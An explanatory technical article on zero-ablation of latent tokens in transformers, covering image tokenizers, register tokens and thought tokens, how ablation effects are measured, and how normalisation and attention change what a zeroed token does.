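# Zero-ablation of latent tokens in transformers and the limits of what it shows

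## What latent tokens are and what the zeroing test asks

Zero-ablation tests what one vector inside a neural network contributes. The experimenter replaces the vector in a trained network with zeros, runs the rest of the computation as usual, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers often apply the test to latent tokens in transformers, the design behind most current language and image models. A latent token is a vector that occupies a token position but doesn't represent a word or a piece of an image. Training determines its role and contents, so researchers have to discover them by experiment.

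### How a transformer handles tokens

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In text, each word or fragment of a word gets one token. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers passing through stacks of six layers.

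Each layer does two things. It first moves information between positions, by attention. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position $j$, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, divides by the square root of the key's length $d$ (the count of its numbers), and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The update is the average of all the values under those weights:

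$$a_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,v_k, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_k/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and a latent token can influence other tokens only to the extent that they attend to it.

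Both steps add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so each position carries a running total from the first layer to the last. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and much other work call this total the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to addressable memory, in which attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer, read from parts of the stream and write back to parts of it. A token therefore has a different value after every layer, and an experimenter who wants to overwrite it must choose where.

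Transformers also rescale these vectors in a step called layer normalisation. In the simplified form that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses, the network divides each vector by its length. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

Many transformers have an encoder, which turns the input into a list of vectors, and a decoder, which builds the output from that list. If the output is meant to be a copy of the input, the pair is called an autoencoder, and the vectors are a compressed description of the input.

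### Three kinds of latent token

What zeroing can reveal about a latent token depends heavily on what else reaches the output.

An image tokenizer compresses a picture into a short list of tokens so that a generative model can work on the list instead of on pixels. Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*, built TiTok, which compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 32 tokens. Its encoder receives 256 patch tokens and 32 learned query tokens, which are trained starting vectors that are the same for every picture. At each layer, attention moves information from the patch tokens into the query tokens. The encoder then discards the patch tokens, so only the 32 query tokens, now called latent tokens, carry information about the picture forward. A quantiser replaces each latent token with the nearest entry in a codebook of 4,096 trained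 vectors. Identifying one entry out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so the whole picture fits in 384 bits, or 48 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the raw pixels.

TiTok's decoder receives the 32 quantised vectors and 256 copies of a single mask token, one for each patch it has to fill in. The copies are the same for every picture, so the 32 latent tokens are a bottleneck, meaning that anything the decoder gets right about a particular picture, beyond what is true of pictures in general, must come through them.

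Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, use the same layout on a different input. Their autoencoder, FlatDINO, compresses the 256 patch vectors that the vision model DINOv2 computes for an image, each 768 numbers long, into 32 latent tokens. It has no codebook, so the tokens can take any value. Calvo-González and Fleuret call their learned query tokens "registers", which is unfortunate because the name already referred to something with a quite different place in the network.

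*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced register tokens in the usual sense. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 had norms roughly ten times as large as the others, mostly in uniform areas of background. These outliers held little information about their own patch but much about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches as storage. When they added a few extra trained tokens to the input, four in most of their experiments, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens.

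The network processes a register token alongside the image patches in every layer, then discards it. Downstream tasks use only the patch tokens and the [CLS] token, which summarises the image, so a register can contribute only by passing information to those tokens through attention before it is discarded. The patch tokens carry the image through the whole network with or without the register. Some language models use similar tokens. In *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) insert trained vectors with no verbal meaning among the words of a text. These vectors influence later predictions through attention, while the words themselves remain available to the model.

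Thought tokens differ from both in that the model produces them before it answers and then takes them as input. A language model ordinarily converts its last hidden state (the vector at the top of the residual stream) into a word and takes that word as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) skips the conversion and feeds the hidden state back in. Several groups have since built vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with a similar sequence of vectors meant to serve as visual thinking. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) studies what such models do with these vectors. When the model answers, it has access to the question and the image as well as the thought tokens, and it may well get all the information it needs from the question and the image.

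An experimenter can change the routes by which a model gets information from an image. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a vision-language model that has latent tokens as well as direct access to the image. It also describes a mask that blocks the direct access, so that image information can reach the model only through the latent tokens. With the mask on and the latent tokens removed, the model had no route to the image, and its accuracy on a localisation task fell to 43.44%, compared with roughly 80% when it had direct access.

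### The measurement

Call the latent tokens for one input $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and let $r$ stand for everything else about that input that reaches the output. The part of the network downstream of the tokens is then a function $f(z_1, \dots, z_K; r)$. For an image tokenizer $r$ is empty. For registers it consists of the patch tokens and the [CLS] token, and for thought tokens it is the question and the image. The zeroing test scores token $i$ as

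$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| f\big(z^{(n)}_1, \dots, z^{(n)}_i, \dots, z^{(n)}_K;\, r^{(n)}\big) - f\big(z^{(n)}_1, \dots, 0, \dots, z^{(n)}_K;\, r^{(n)}\big) \right\|$$

The score for token $i$ is the average distance, over $N$ inputs, between the network's output with all tokens intact and its output with token $i$ set to zero. Suppose the intact output for one input is (2, 5, 1) and the output with the token zeroed is (2, 1, 4). The differences are 0, 4 and 3, so the distance is √(0 + 16 + 9) = 5. If a second input gives a distance of 3, the token's score over the two inputs is 4.

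Calvo-González and Fleuret run the test in this form on FlatDINO, one token at a time, averaging over 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. When the output can be right or wrong, researchers usually report the fall in accuracy instead of a distance, but the logic is the same. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, liken zeroing to lesion studies in neuroscience, an older method that damages tissue and infers its function from the resulting deficit.

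The word "ablation" also has a more common meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In the usual "ablation study", researchers train the model again without some part, or with a different amount of it, and compare the finished models. Darcet and colleagues ablate registers in this sense when they train separate DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them. Yu and colleagues do the same when they enlarge TiTok's codebook or lengthen its training and measure the effect of each change. The FlatDINO paper uses both senses within a page of each other. It "ablates" the number of tokens by training a new model for each setting, and then ablates single tokens by zeroing them in a trained model.

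Retraining a model without a part and zeroing that part in a trained model can give very different numbers. Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2 classified 84.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly when trained without registers and 84.8% when trained with them, a difference of half a percentage point. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the registers of a trained DINOv2 reduces performance far more. The results differ because a network trained without registers learns to work without them, whereas a network that loses them after training gets no further training to adjust. Retraining therefore measures whether a model of this kind needs the part, while zeroing measures the effect of removing it from one particular set of trained weights.

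### Four claims that one result is taken to prove

Suppose that zeroing a token makes accuracy drop by twenty points. It is tempting to conclude that the token "encodes" something important, and that phrase can mean any of four things:

- Someone could decode information from the token, for instance the class of the image.
- The output depends on the token's content, meaning what is specific to this input in its vector.
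- The output depends only on the token's presence. Some normal-looking vector has to fill the position, but any normal-looking vector would do.
- No other token could supply the information.

Researchers test decoding without zeroing, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the token's vector alone. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on DINOv2 and correctly predicted the ImageNet class from a single register token 83.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the [CLS] token and 73.3% for a patch token from the middle of the picture. The register therefore contains information about the class, but a probe can't show whether the rest of the network uses it, because the probe is not part of that network. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about thought tokens, which is that a model may learn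 to predict the right vectors without using their content when it answers.

The drop in performance could come from losing the tokens' content or from losing their presence, since zeroing removes both. To separate the two, the experimenter has to replace the content with something ordinary. Claiming that nothing else could supply the information is stronger than claiming that the network depends on the content. A network may use a token on every input even when the same information is available from another token or directly from the image.

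The postcode on a parcel shows how the four differ. Anyone can read it, so it is decodable whether or not the depot's sorting machine uses it. If replacing it with a different valid postcode sends the parcel to a different town, the machine depends on the postcode's content. But the machine may instead sort by the name of the town and reject any label that lacks a valid postcode. Any valid postcode will then get the parcel to the right place, and only the presence of one matters. A machine that does sort by postcode may still be able to fall back on the street and town, in which case the postcode is useful but isn't the only source of the destination.

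Zeroing a latent token replaces its vector with zeros, which the network processes like any other value. If performance drops, the network may have depended on the information in the token, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its processing. If performance holds, the network may not use the token at all, or it may have inferred the missing information from other tokens.

The first ambiguity is distribution shift. The zero vector can be so unlike anything in the network's training that later layers behave unpredictably, so a large change in the output may not mean that any information was lost. The second is redundancy. If the same information is available from more than one token or route, zeroing one of them changes the output little, even when the output depends heavily on that information.

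## Running the test one token at a time and choosing what to measure

FlatDINO suits the zeroing test because its decoder gets all its information about the picture from 32 latent tokens. Calvo-González and Fleuret zero the tokens one at a time and record where in the picture the output changes and by how much.

### From one zeroed token to a heatmap

DINOv2 represents a photograph as a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patch vectors, and FlatDINO's decoder reconstructs all of them from the 32 tokens. The experimenter first runs the decoder with every token intact to get a reference reconstruction, then sets token 1 to zeros, leaves the other 31 unchanged and runs the decoder again. For each patch, the distance between the two reconstructed vectors measures how much that patch depended on token 1. Doing this for all 32 tokens takes 33 decoder runs per photograph, including the reference, or 330,000 for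 the 10,000 photographs in the experiment. The encoder runs only once per photograph.

Write $\hat{x}_p$ for the intact reconstruction of patch $p$ and $\hat{x}_p^{(-i)}$ for its reconstruction with token $i$ zeroed. The value for patch $p$ in the heatmap of token $i$ is

$$h_i(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\hat{x}_p^{\,n} - \hat{x}_p^{\,n,(-i)}\right\|$$

This is the score from the previous section, except that it keeps the patches separate. The 256 values for one token form a picture of its influence when laid out on the grid.

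Most tokens affect a single compact group of neighbouring patches. Nothing in FlatDINO's design assigns tokens to regions, so the division must have emerged in training. Token 26, however, has a weak influence across the whole grid. Calvo-González and Fleuret also ran some of the altered patch vectors through a second decoder that produces pixels. In those examples, zeroing token 0, 5, 6 or 24 damages one area of the picture, while zeroing token 26 changes the background and leaves the foreground object mostly unchanged.

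The paper is inconsistent about which model has this single global token. Calvo-González and Fleuret trained two main versions with 32 tokens, one with 64 numbers per token and one with 128. In the caption to the main heatmaps, they name the 64-number version. But when they discuss image generation, they count five global tokens in that version (tokens 0, 4, 10, 17 and 24, according to Appendix E) and only one in the 128-number version. The most likely explanation is an error in the caption, since token 26 isn't among the five, tokens 0 and 24 have local effects in the example pictures, and the appendix describes the heatmaps in the main text as those of the 128-number version. The count matters because they suspect that the extra global tokens explain why their image generator learned more slowly on the 64-number version.

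With 64 tokens, the blobs return but are smaller, and four tokens have a global influence. With 16 tokens, most affect a horizontal stripe across the full width of the picture. If 16 tokens divided the grid evenly, each would cover 16 patches, which could form one row or a four-by-four block. The block looks like the better choice because DINOv2's patch vectors become less alike with distance, and the block's farthest corners are about 4 patches apart, while the ends of the row are 15 apart.

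Calvo-González and Fleuret propose that the stripes explain a loss of quality at 16 tokens. They measure quality by rFID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and real pictures. A lower rFID means a closer match. With 2,048 numbers in total per picture, rFID was 0.96 with 64 tokens, 0.97 with 32 and 1.19 with 16. Their explanation is plausible but untested. They also call the change from blobs to stripes a phase transition, but three token counts are too few to tell an abrupt change from a gradual one.

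Appendix E contains one more variation, in which the encoder and decoder each get four extra register tokens to absorb global information. Some latent tokens still specialise in the background. Although Calvo-González and Fleuret vary the model, they make all the heatmaps in the appendix by replacing latent tokens with zeros, so they have no comparison with other replacements, such as a token's average value or a token from another picture.

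### Where the output is sensitive and what the token encodes

Such a heatmap is good evidence of where the output is sensitive to a token, but much weaker evidence of what the token encodes. If zeroing a token changes the top left corner of the picture, the token might encode the colour of the sky there, the outline of a roof, or a correction to something that a neighbouring token encodes. The heatmap would show the same blob in each case. Calvo-González and Fleuret suggest that token 26 encodes "scene context", but the heatmap and example pictures support the narrower claim that the reconstruction of the background depends on this token.

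Averaging over photographs also blurs the map. A token that affects the background in every picture affects different patches each time, because the background is in different places. The average is therefore diffuse even if the effect in each picture has a sharp boundary. The same would happen with a token that affected the main object. Individual examples are the only way to tell such tokens from one that acts everywhere, so the pictures for token 26 are more informative than its heatmap.

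To find out what a token encodes, an experimenter has to vary its value and see what changes in the picture. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with TiTok in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*. They first sorted ImageNet photographs by high-level properties using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. For each of the 32 token positions, they then computed the average vector in every group and measured how far apart the averages were. For several properties, the averages differed strongly at a few positions and hardly at all at most of the others.

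They then changed the tokens at those positions. TiTok's codebook is small enough that they could try every entry at a position and keep the one that altered the picture most. The changes mostly matched the property that the first analysis had assigned to the position. They also copied single tokens from one picture to another, which reliably transferred lighting, background blur and sharpness, even between unrelated pictures, but only occasionally transferred an animal's pose. A zeroing heatmap for a lighting token would presumably show an influence spread across the whole image, without showing that the token affects lighting.

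### Is zero an ordinary value for these tokens?

The heatmaps measure lost information only if the decoder copes sensibly with a vector of zeros. That is more likely if zeros resemble the tokens it received in training, and FlatDINO looks favourable in this respect. It is a variational autoencoder, which means that its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in a token. Training adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for departing from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For each number the penalty is

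$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the penalty did its job fully, a zero vector would sit at the exact centre of the distribution.

In practice the penalty is very weak. The version with 128 numbers per token has 4,096 numbers in total, and Calvo-González and Fleuret multiply the summed penalty by $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. If the encoder moved every mean from 0 to 3 and kept the spreads at 1, each number would add 4.5 to the penalty, for a total of 18,432, but the training loss would rise by only 0.0023. When they weighted the penalty more heavily, the autoencoder collapsed and its latents no longer preserved the input.

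Such tiny weights are standard. Dieleman (2025) argues in *Generative modelling in latent space* that they leave the penalty far too weak to make latents Gaussian, and that it mainly suppresses outliers and limits the overall scale. So there is little reason to assume that FlatDINO's tokens centre on zero.

Even for perfectly Gaussian tokens, a vector of zeros would be a strange input, because a token's numbers are often near zero individually but practically never all at once. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector is the sum of $d$ squared numbers that average 1 each, so its mean is $d$. The documentation of Stan, a program for statistical modelling, uses this fact to show that random draws rarely land near the centre. Typical lengths are close to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for a token of 64 numbers and 11.3 for one of 128. More than 99% of random 64-number vectors have lengths between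 6 and 10.

FlatDINO's Appendix B gives a rough idea of how much disturbance the decoder tolerates. Calvo-González and Fleuret added random noise to the latent tokens and found no visible change in the pictures when the noise had a spread below 0.2. A typical Gaussian token of 128 numbers has a length of about 11.3, so noise at that limit moves it by about 0.2 × 11.3 = 2.3. Zeroing the token moves it by 11.3, five times as far. The comparison is loose, since the noise went into all the tokens at once and the real tokens may be longer or shorter than Gaussian ones. Measuring the real tokens would easily resolve the uncertainty about length.

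If a zero vector made the decoder malfunction generally, the damage would probably spread over the whole image. For most tokens it stays within one blob, which is some reassurance that this isn't happening. This reasoning doesn't apply to token 26 or the other global tokens, because lost information and a general malfunction would both cause widespread damage.

### Random codebook entries and spatial entropy

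The decoder of a codebook tokenizer receives only codebook entries, and a vector of zeros is generally not one of them. Researchers therefore tend to replace a token with a random entry instead. Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-D-Piece* to check a training technique. One-D-Piece follows TiTok's design but represents a picture with 1 to 256 tokens. The technique cuts a random number of tokens off the end of the list during training, to concentrate the most important information at the start.

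To see whether it had, they replaced each token in turn with a random codebook entry and added up the absolute changes in the pixels. The first tokens had by far the largest effect, whereas in TiTok the tokens with large effects were scattered. Early tokens influenced the whole picture, many middle and later ones influenced a particular region, and the very last ones had almost no effect. Miwa and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis did not make clear what the first tokens contain, so they grouped pictures that shared a first token and found that these resembled one another overall, especially in their backgrounds.

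Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş (2026), in *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?*, apply the same test to two tokenizers that differ only in where their latent tokens come from. One uses learned query tokens, which they call register tokens, and the other uses the encoder's patch tokens. Both have 256 latent tokens and a codebook of 16,384 entries, and were trained with a random number of tokens cut from the end of the list.

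Schenkel and colleagues also reduce each heatmap to a single number for how widely a token's influence spreads. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the total squared pixel change in patch $j$ when they replace token $i$. Dividing by the sum over all patches gives the share $q_{i,j}$ of the change that falls in patch $j$, and the spatial entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{P} q_{i,j}\,\ln q_{i,j}, \qquad q_{i,j} = \frac{s_{i,j}}{\sum_{k} s_{i,k}}$$

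The entropy is 0 if the whole change falls in one patch and reaches its maximum, $\ln P$, if the change is equal in all $P$ patches. Raising $e$ to the power $H_i$ converts it into an effective number of patches. Here are four invented tokens in a picture with only four patches:

| Token | Change in each patch | Total change | Entropy | Effective number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
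| B | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 16 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 1.39 | 4 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 4 |

For token B the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.26 = 1.21 after rounding. Tokens C and D have the same entropy, although C changes the picture 10,000 times as much. Dividing by the total removes the size of the effect, so a token with high entropy can be one that strongly affects the whole picture or one that does almost nothing.

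Latents made from patch tokens had mostly local effects, while those of the learned query tokens were generally more diffuse. Effects became even more diffuse when Schenkel and colleagues trained the decoder to match DINOv2's features as well as the picture. This also made the query tokens' entropies cluster at the maximum, which they attribute to "dead" tokens that contribute almost nothing. They also found many query tokens, particularly late in the list, whose replacement barely changed the picture.

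Their reconstruction scores support this reading. For query tokens with the extra objective, using all 256 tokens instead of the first 192 improved rFID only from 1.69 to 1.67 and didn't improve pixel accuracy at all. Without the extra objective, the last 64 tokens improved rFID from 1.46 to 1.29. The comparison is useful because the decoder had trained on shortened lists, so leaving out the last tokens doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. Low sensitivity is harder to interpret for a single token in the middle of the list, since other tokens may hold the same information.

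### Measuring a change in a picture

FlatDINO's heatmaps use distances between DINOv2 features, while the other two studies use pixels. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. When Miwa and colleagues compared One-D-Piece with JPEG at its lowest quality setting, JPEG had better pixel accuracy, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.99 against 19.04 for their largest model (higher is better). But JPEG matched real pictures far worse, with an rFID of 113.3 against 1.08.

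Dieleman explains why the two kinds of measure disagree. In a picture of a dog in a field, a decoder can change many pixels by drawing different blades of grass from the original without anyone noticing, but an equally large change to the dog's eyes would be obvious. Ablation has the same problem because replacing a token may cause the decoder to redraw the grass. The token will then score as important for that region on a pixel measure, even though the region looks the same as before.

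Pixel distances also give most of their weight to a few broad patterns. Calvo-González and Fleuret found that 21 directions out of 588 account for 95% of the variance in pixel patches, while DINOv2's patch vectors need 594 out of 768. A pixel distance therefore mostly compares coarse brightness and colour, and fine detail counts for little. Feature distances spread their weight more evenly, but they depend on which differences the feature model was trained to discard. DINOv2 was trained on pictures with randomly altered colours, so its features may understate a change of colour. This is not a problem for FlatDINO, because its decoder outputs patch features and its tokens are computed only from patch features.

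Squaring the changes can also make a token look more local. Suppose the absolute changes in four patches, treated as one pixel each, are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their spatial entropy is 1.21, as for token B. Squaring them gives 16, 4, 1 and 1, and the entropy falls to 0.82. Entropies from Schenkel and colleagues, which use squared changes, therefore aren't comparable with heatmaps built from absolute changes.

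The experimenter must also choose whether to compare the altered output with the intact reconstruction or with the original picture. Suppose a pixel's true value is 10 and its intact reconstruction is 8. If replacing a token moves it to 12, the squared difference between the two reconstructions is 16, but the reconstruction error hasn't changed because both are off by 2. Comparing with the intact reconstruction measures how much the output depends on the token, while the change in error relative to the original picture measures whether the token makes the output better. Schenkel and colleagues describe the first measure in their text and the second in the caption to their heatmaps. Their entropy formula requires the first because it uses shares, which can't be negative as a change in error can.

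### Measuring a change in an answer

Models that choose among words or labels output a probability for each option, so the effect of an ablation can be measured in several ways. Suppose a model chooses among three answers, the first of which is correct. It gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and zeroing a token changes these to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

Accuracy doesn't change, because the first answer is still the most probable. The log-probability of the correct answer falls by $\ln(0.6/0.45) = 0.29$. The margin of the correct answer over its closest rival, measured in log-probabilities, falls from 0.69 to 0.12, which shows how near the model came to switching. KL divergence, which served above as a training penalty, can also compare the two sets of probabilities without reference to the correct answer:

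$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k} = 0.173 - 0.086 - 0.041 = 0.046$$

Accuracy shows whether the token matters for the task as users experience it, but it misses changes too small to switch the model's answer. Log-probability and the margin detect smaller effects and show whether they help or harm the correct answer. KL divergence detects any shift in the output probabilities, including one between two wrong answers. It is the most demanding of the four measures for testing a claim that a model ignores a token, because the probabilities can change a good deal while accuracy stays the same.

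### What an average conceals

Signed measures can cancel when averaged over inputs. If the second answer had been correct in the example above, zeroing the token would have raised the correct answer's log-probability by 0.29. Averaged over one input of each kind, the change in log-probability is zero, although the token affected both. The KL divergence is 0.046 each time and can't cancel, because it is never negative. Accuracy has the same problem as log-probability. If zeroing a token makes 50 of 1,000 answers wrong that were right and corrects 45 that were wrong, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, although 95 answers changed. Counting the changes in both directions takes no extra computation.

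Distances like the ones behind FlatDINO's heatmaps don't cancel when averaged, but the average can still hide rare effects. A token that changes the output by 30 for one picture in 100 and by nothing for the rest has an average score of 0.3, the same as a token that changes the output by 0.3 for every picture. An experimenter who looks only at averages would rate both as equally minor, even though the first might encode something specific that few photographs contain, such as printed text. The experimenter can distinguish them by looking at each token's largest changes and the inputs that produce them.

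Averages can also mislead when researchers compare two sets of inputs. Suppose that, in every kind of text, zeroing a token lowers a language model's accuracy by 40 percentage points when the next item is a blank space and by 2 points when it is a word. In mathematical solutions where 10% of the items are spaces, the average loss is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 points. In encyclopedia articles with 2% spaces, it is about 2.8 points. This difference comes entirely from how often the model has to predict a space, but it could make the token look specialised for mathematics.

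Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found a real case. Their experiment disturbs layers instead of zeroing tokens, but it averages over predictions in the same way. They compared GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In either the first or the last third of a model's layers, they blended each vector with 20% of the average vector for that position. They then measured the loss of accuracy, $D$, in predicting the text token three places beyond what the model had read, and combined the losses into one contrast:

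$$\left(D_{\text{early}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{early}}^{\text{wiki}}\right) - \left(D_{\text{late}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{late}}^{\text{wiki}}\right)$$

A positive value suggests that early layers matter especially for mathematics. It was positive in all three models that Li and colleagues analysed in full, as the first column shows:

| Model | All targets | Without whitespace | Wikitext's mix of targets for both |
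|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | −0.025 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | −0.013 | +0.007 |

The whole positive effect came from whitespace. The space before a number is often a separate token in GSM8K, so whitespace makes up 8 to 10% of the targets there, compared with less than 3% in Wikitext. When Li and colleagues disturbed the late layers, the models predicted a single space at 70 to 91% of all positions in GSM8K, which raised accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Disturbing the late layers therefore appeared to do little harm to mathematics, which made the early layers look important by comparison.

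The last column is less uniform because it includes whitespace and only equalises how often each kind of target occurs. In Gemma, the effect on whitespace is so large that the total stays above zero even with Wikitext's small share of whitespace. Removing whitespace leaves no positive effect on the other targets in any of these models.

Li and colleagues traced a smaller effect, on ordinary words, to another difference between the texts. The undisturbed models predicted more words correctly in GSM8K than in Wikitext, so they had more correct answers to lose. Li and colleagues then separated the words each model had predicted correctly from the rest and gave each group the same weight in both texts. After this adjustment, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They recommend recording each target's identity alongside whether the model predicted it, so that this breakdown needs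 no further runs.

The same mistake can happen with latent tokens for images. If we zeroed FlatDINO's token 26 on a set of landscapes and a set of close-up portraits, the landscapes would probably show a larger average change only because more of their patches are background. Comparing only the background patches would show whether the token does anything different in the two sets.

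## Where to write the zero and what it does inside the network

A zeroed token stays in the sequence. Later layers still compute a query, key and value for it, and other tokens still attend to it, so zeroing can change the output even if the token contained nothing useful. The size of this side effect depends on how the network normalises its vectors and where the experimenter writes the zeros.

### What normalisation does to a vector of zeros

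Most current transformers normalise each vector just before attention reads it. Full LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their spread, and then scales and shifts each number by trained amounts:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $x$ is all zeros, the fraction is zero and the result is $\beta$. The layer then uses its trained matrices $W$ and biases $b$ to compute the key $W_K\beta + b_K$ and the value $W_V\beta + b_V$, which are generally nonzero. Both are the same for every input, so the zeroed token carries no information about the particular picture, but attention still passes its constant value to the other tokens. FlatDINO's decoder uses LayerNorm,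 so its zeroed tokens probably behave this way.

Many language models use RMSNorm, which leaves out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned shift and divides the vector by $r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$. A vector of zeros therefore stays at zero, and in a layer without biases its key and value are zero too.

Zeroing a token has a different effect from shrinking it almost to zero. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, point out that rescaling a vector leaves its normalised direction unchanged. The next attention layer therefore receives practically the same input when a token is shrunk to 1% of its length, but a completely different one when the token is set to exactly zero.

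### Three removals of the same token

Suppose a token attends to three others with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section, and all three values are 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is 1. The experimenter now wants to remove the first of the three tokens.

Under RMSNorm without biases, zeroing its vector changes its score from 2 to 0 and its value from 1 to 0. But softmax exponentiates the scores, and $e^0 = 1$, so the token keeps a place in the sum:

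$$\frac{1\cdot 0 + e^{1}\cdot 1 + e^{0}\cdot 1}{1 + e^{1} + e^{0}} = \frac{3.718}{4.718} = 0.79$$

Masking subtracts a huge number from the latent token's score before softmax, so its exponential is practically zero and the output is 3.718/3.718 = 1. If the experimenter instead leaves the score at 2 and zeroes only the value, the output is 3.718/(7.389 + 3.718) = 0.33.

| Change to the first token | Its weight | Weights of the other two | Output |
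|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 and 0.09 | 1 |
| Vector zeroed | 0.21 | 0.58 and 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Masked | 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 |
| Only value zeroed | 0.67 | 0.24 and 0.09 | 0.33 |

The three removals differ in what they do with the first token's 67% of attention. Masking redistributes it to the other two tokens. Value zeroing leaves it on the first token, where it contributes nothing to the output. Zeroing the vector redistributes most of it but leaves 21% of the total on the first token, which also contributes nothing. Since all three tokens had the same value, the first one contributed nothing that the others lacked, and the drop to 0.79 comes entirely from dilution. If the values had differed, masking would have changed the output as well.

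A zero token dilutes attention most when there are few other tokens. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, gives the general rule that if the exponentials of the existing tokens' scores sum to $Z$, adding a zero token multiplies each of their attention weights by $Z/(Z+1)$. With 31 other tokens that all score 0, each weight falls by about 3%, and it falls by less if some of them score high.

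Zeroing can also increase the attention a token receives, so a token that previously received almost none can look moderately important. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the experimenter zeroes the third token. Its score rises to 0, and its share of the attention rises from 1.3% to 9%. The output falls to 0.91, whereas zeroing only the token's value would have left it at 0.99.

Some networks include this extra 1 in the softmax sum on purpose, so that a layer need not attend to any token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, note that this is equivalent to putting a token with an all-zero key and value at the start of the text. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS was trained with a variant of this. Such a network has already produced diluted outputs during training, so a zeroed token would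 presumably disrupt it less.

### Masking

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, put masking and value zeroing into one formula for the output of an attention head:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)\tilde{V}$$

$Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys of all the tokens, and $\tilde{V}$ contains their values, with those of chosen tokens set to zero. $B$ lowers the chosen tokens' scores by 10, which multiplies their exponentials by about 0.00005 and nearly masks them. Zeroing a token's vector instead changes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ together, which makes the result harder to interpret.

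They also switch off whole heads in their study of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. Switching off the heads that attend mostly to sinks changed the scores of the generated pictures more than switching off other heads did. But several interventions on the sinks themselves had little effect in the diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps. An experiment on a head is therefore poor evidence about the token that head mostly attends to.

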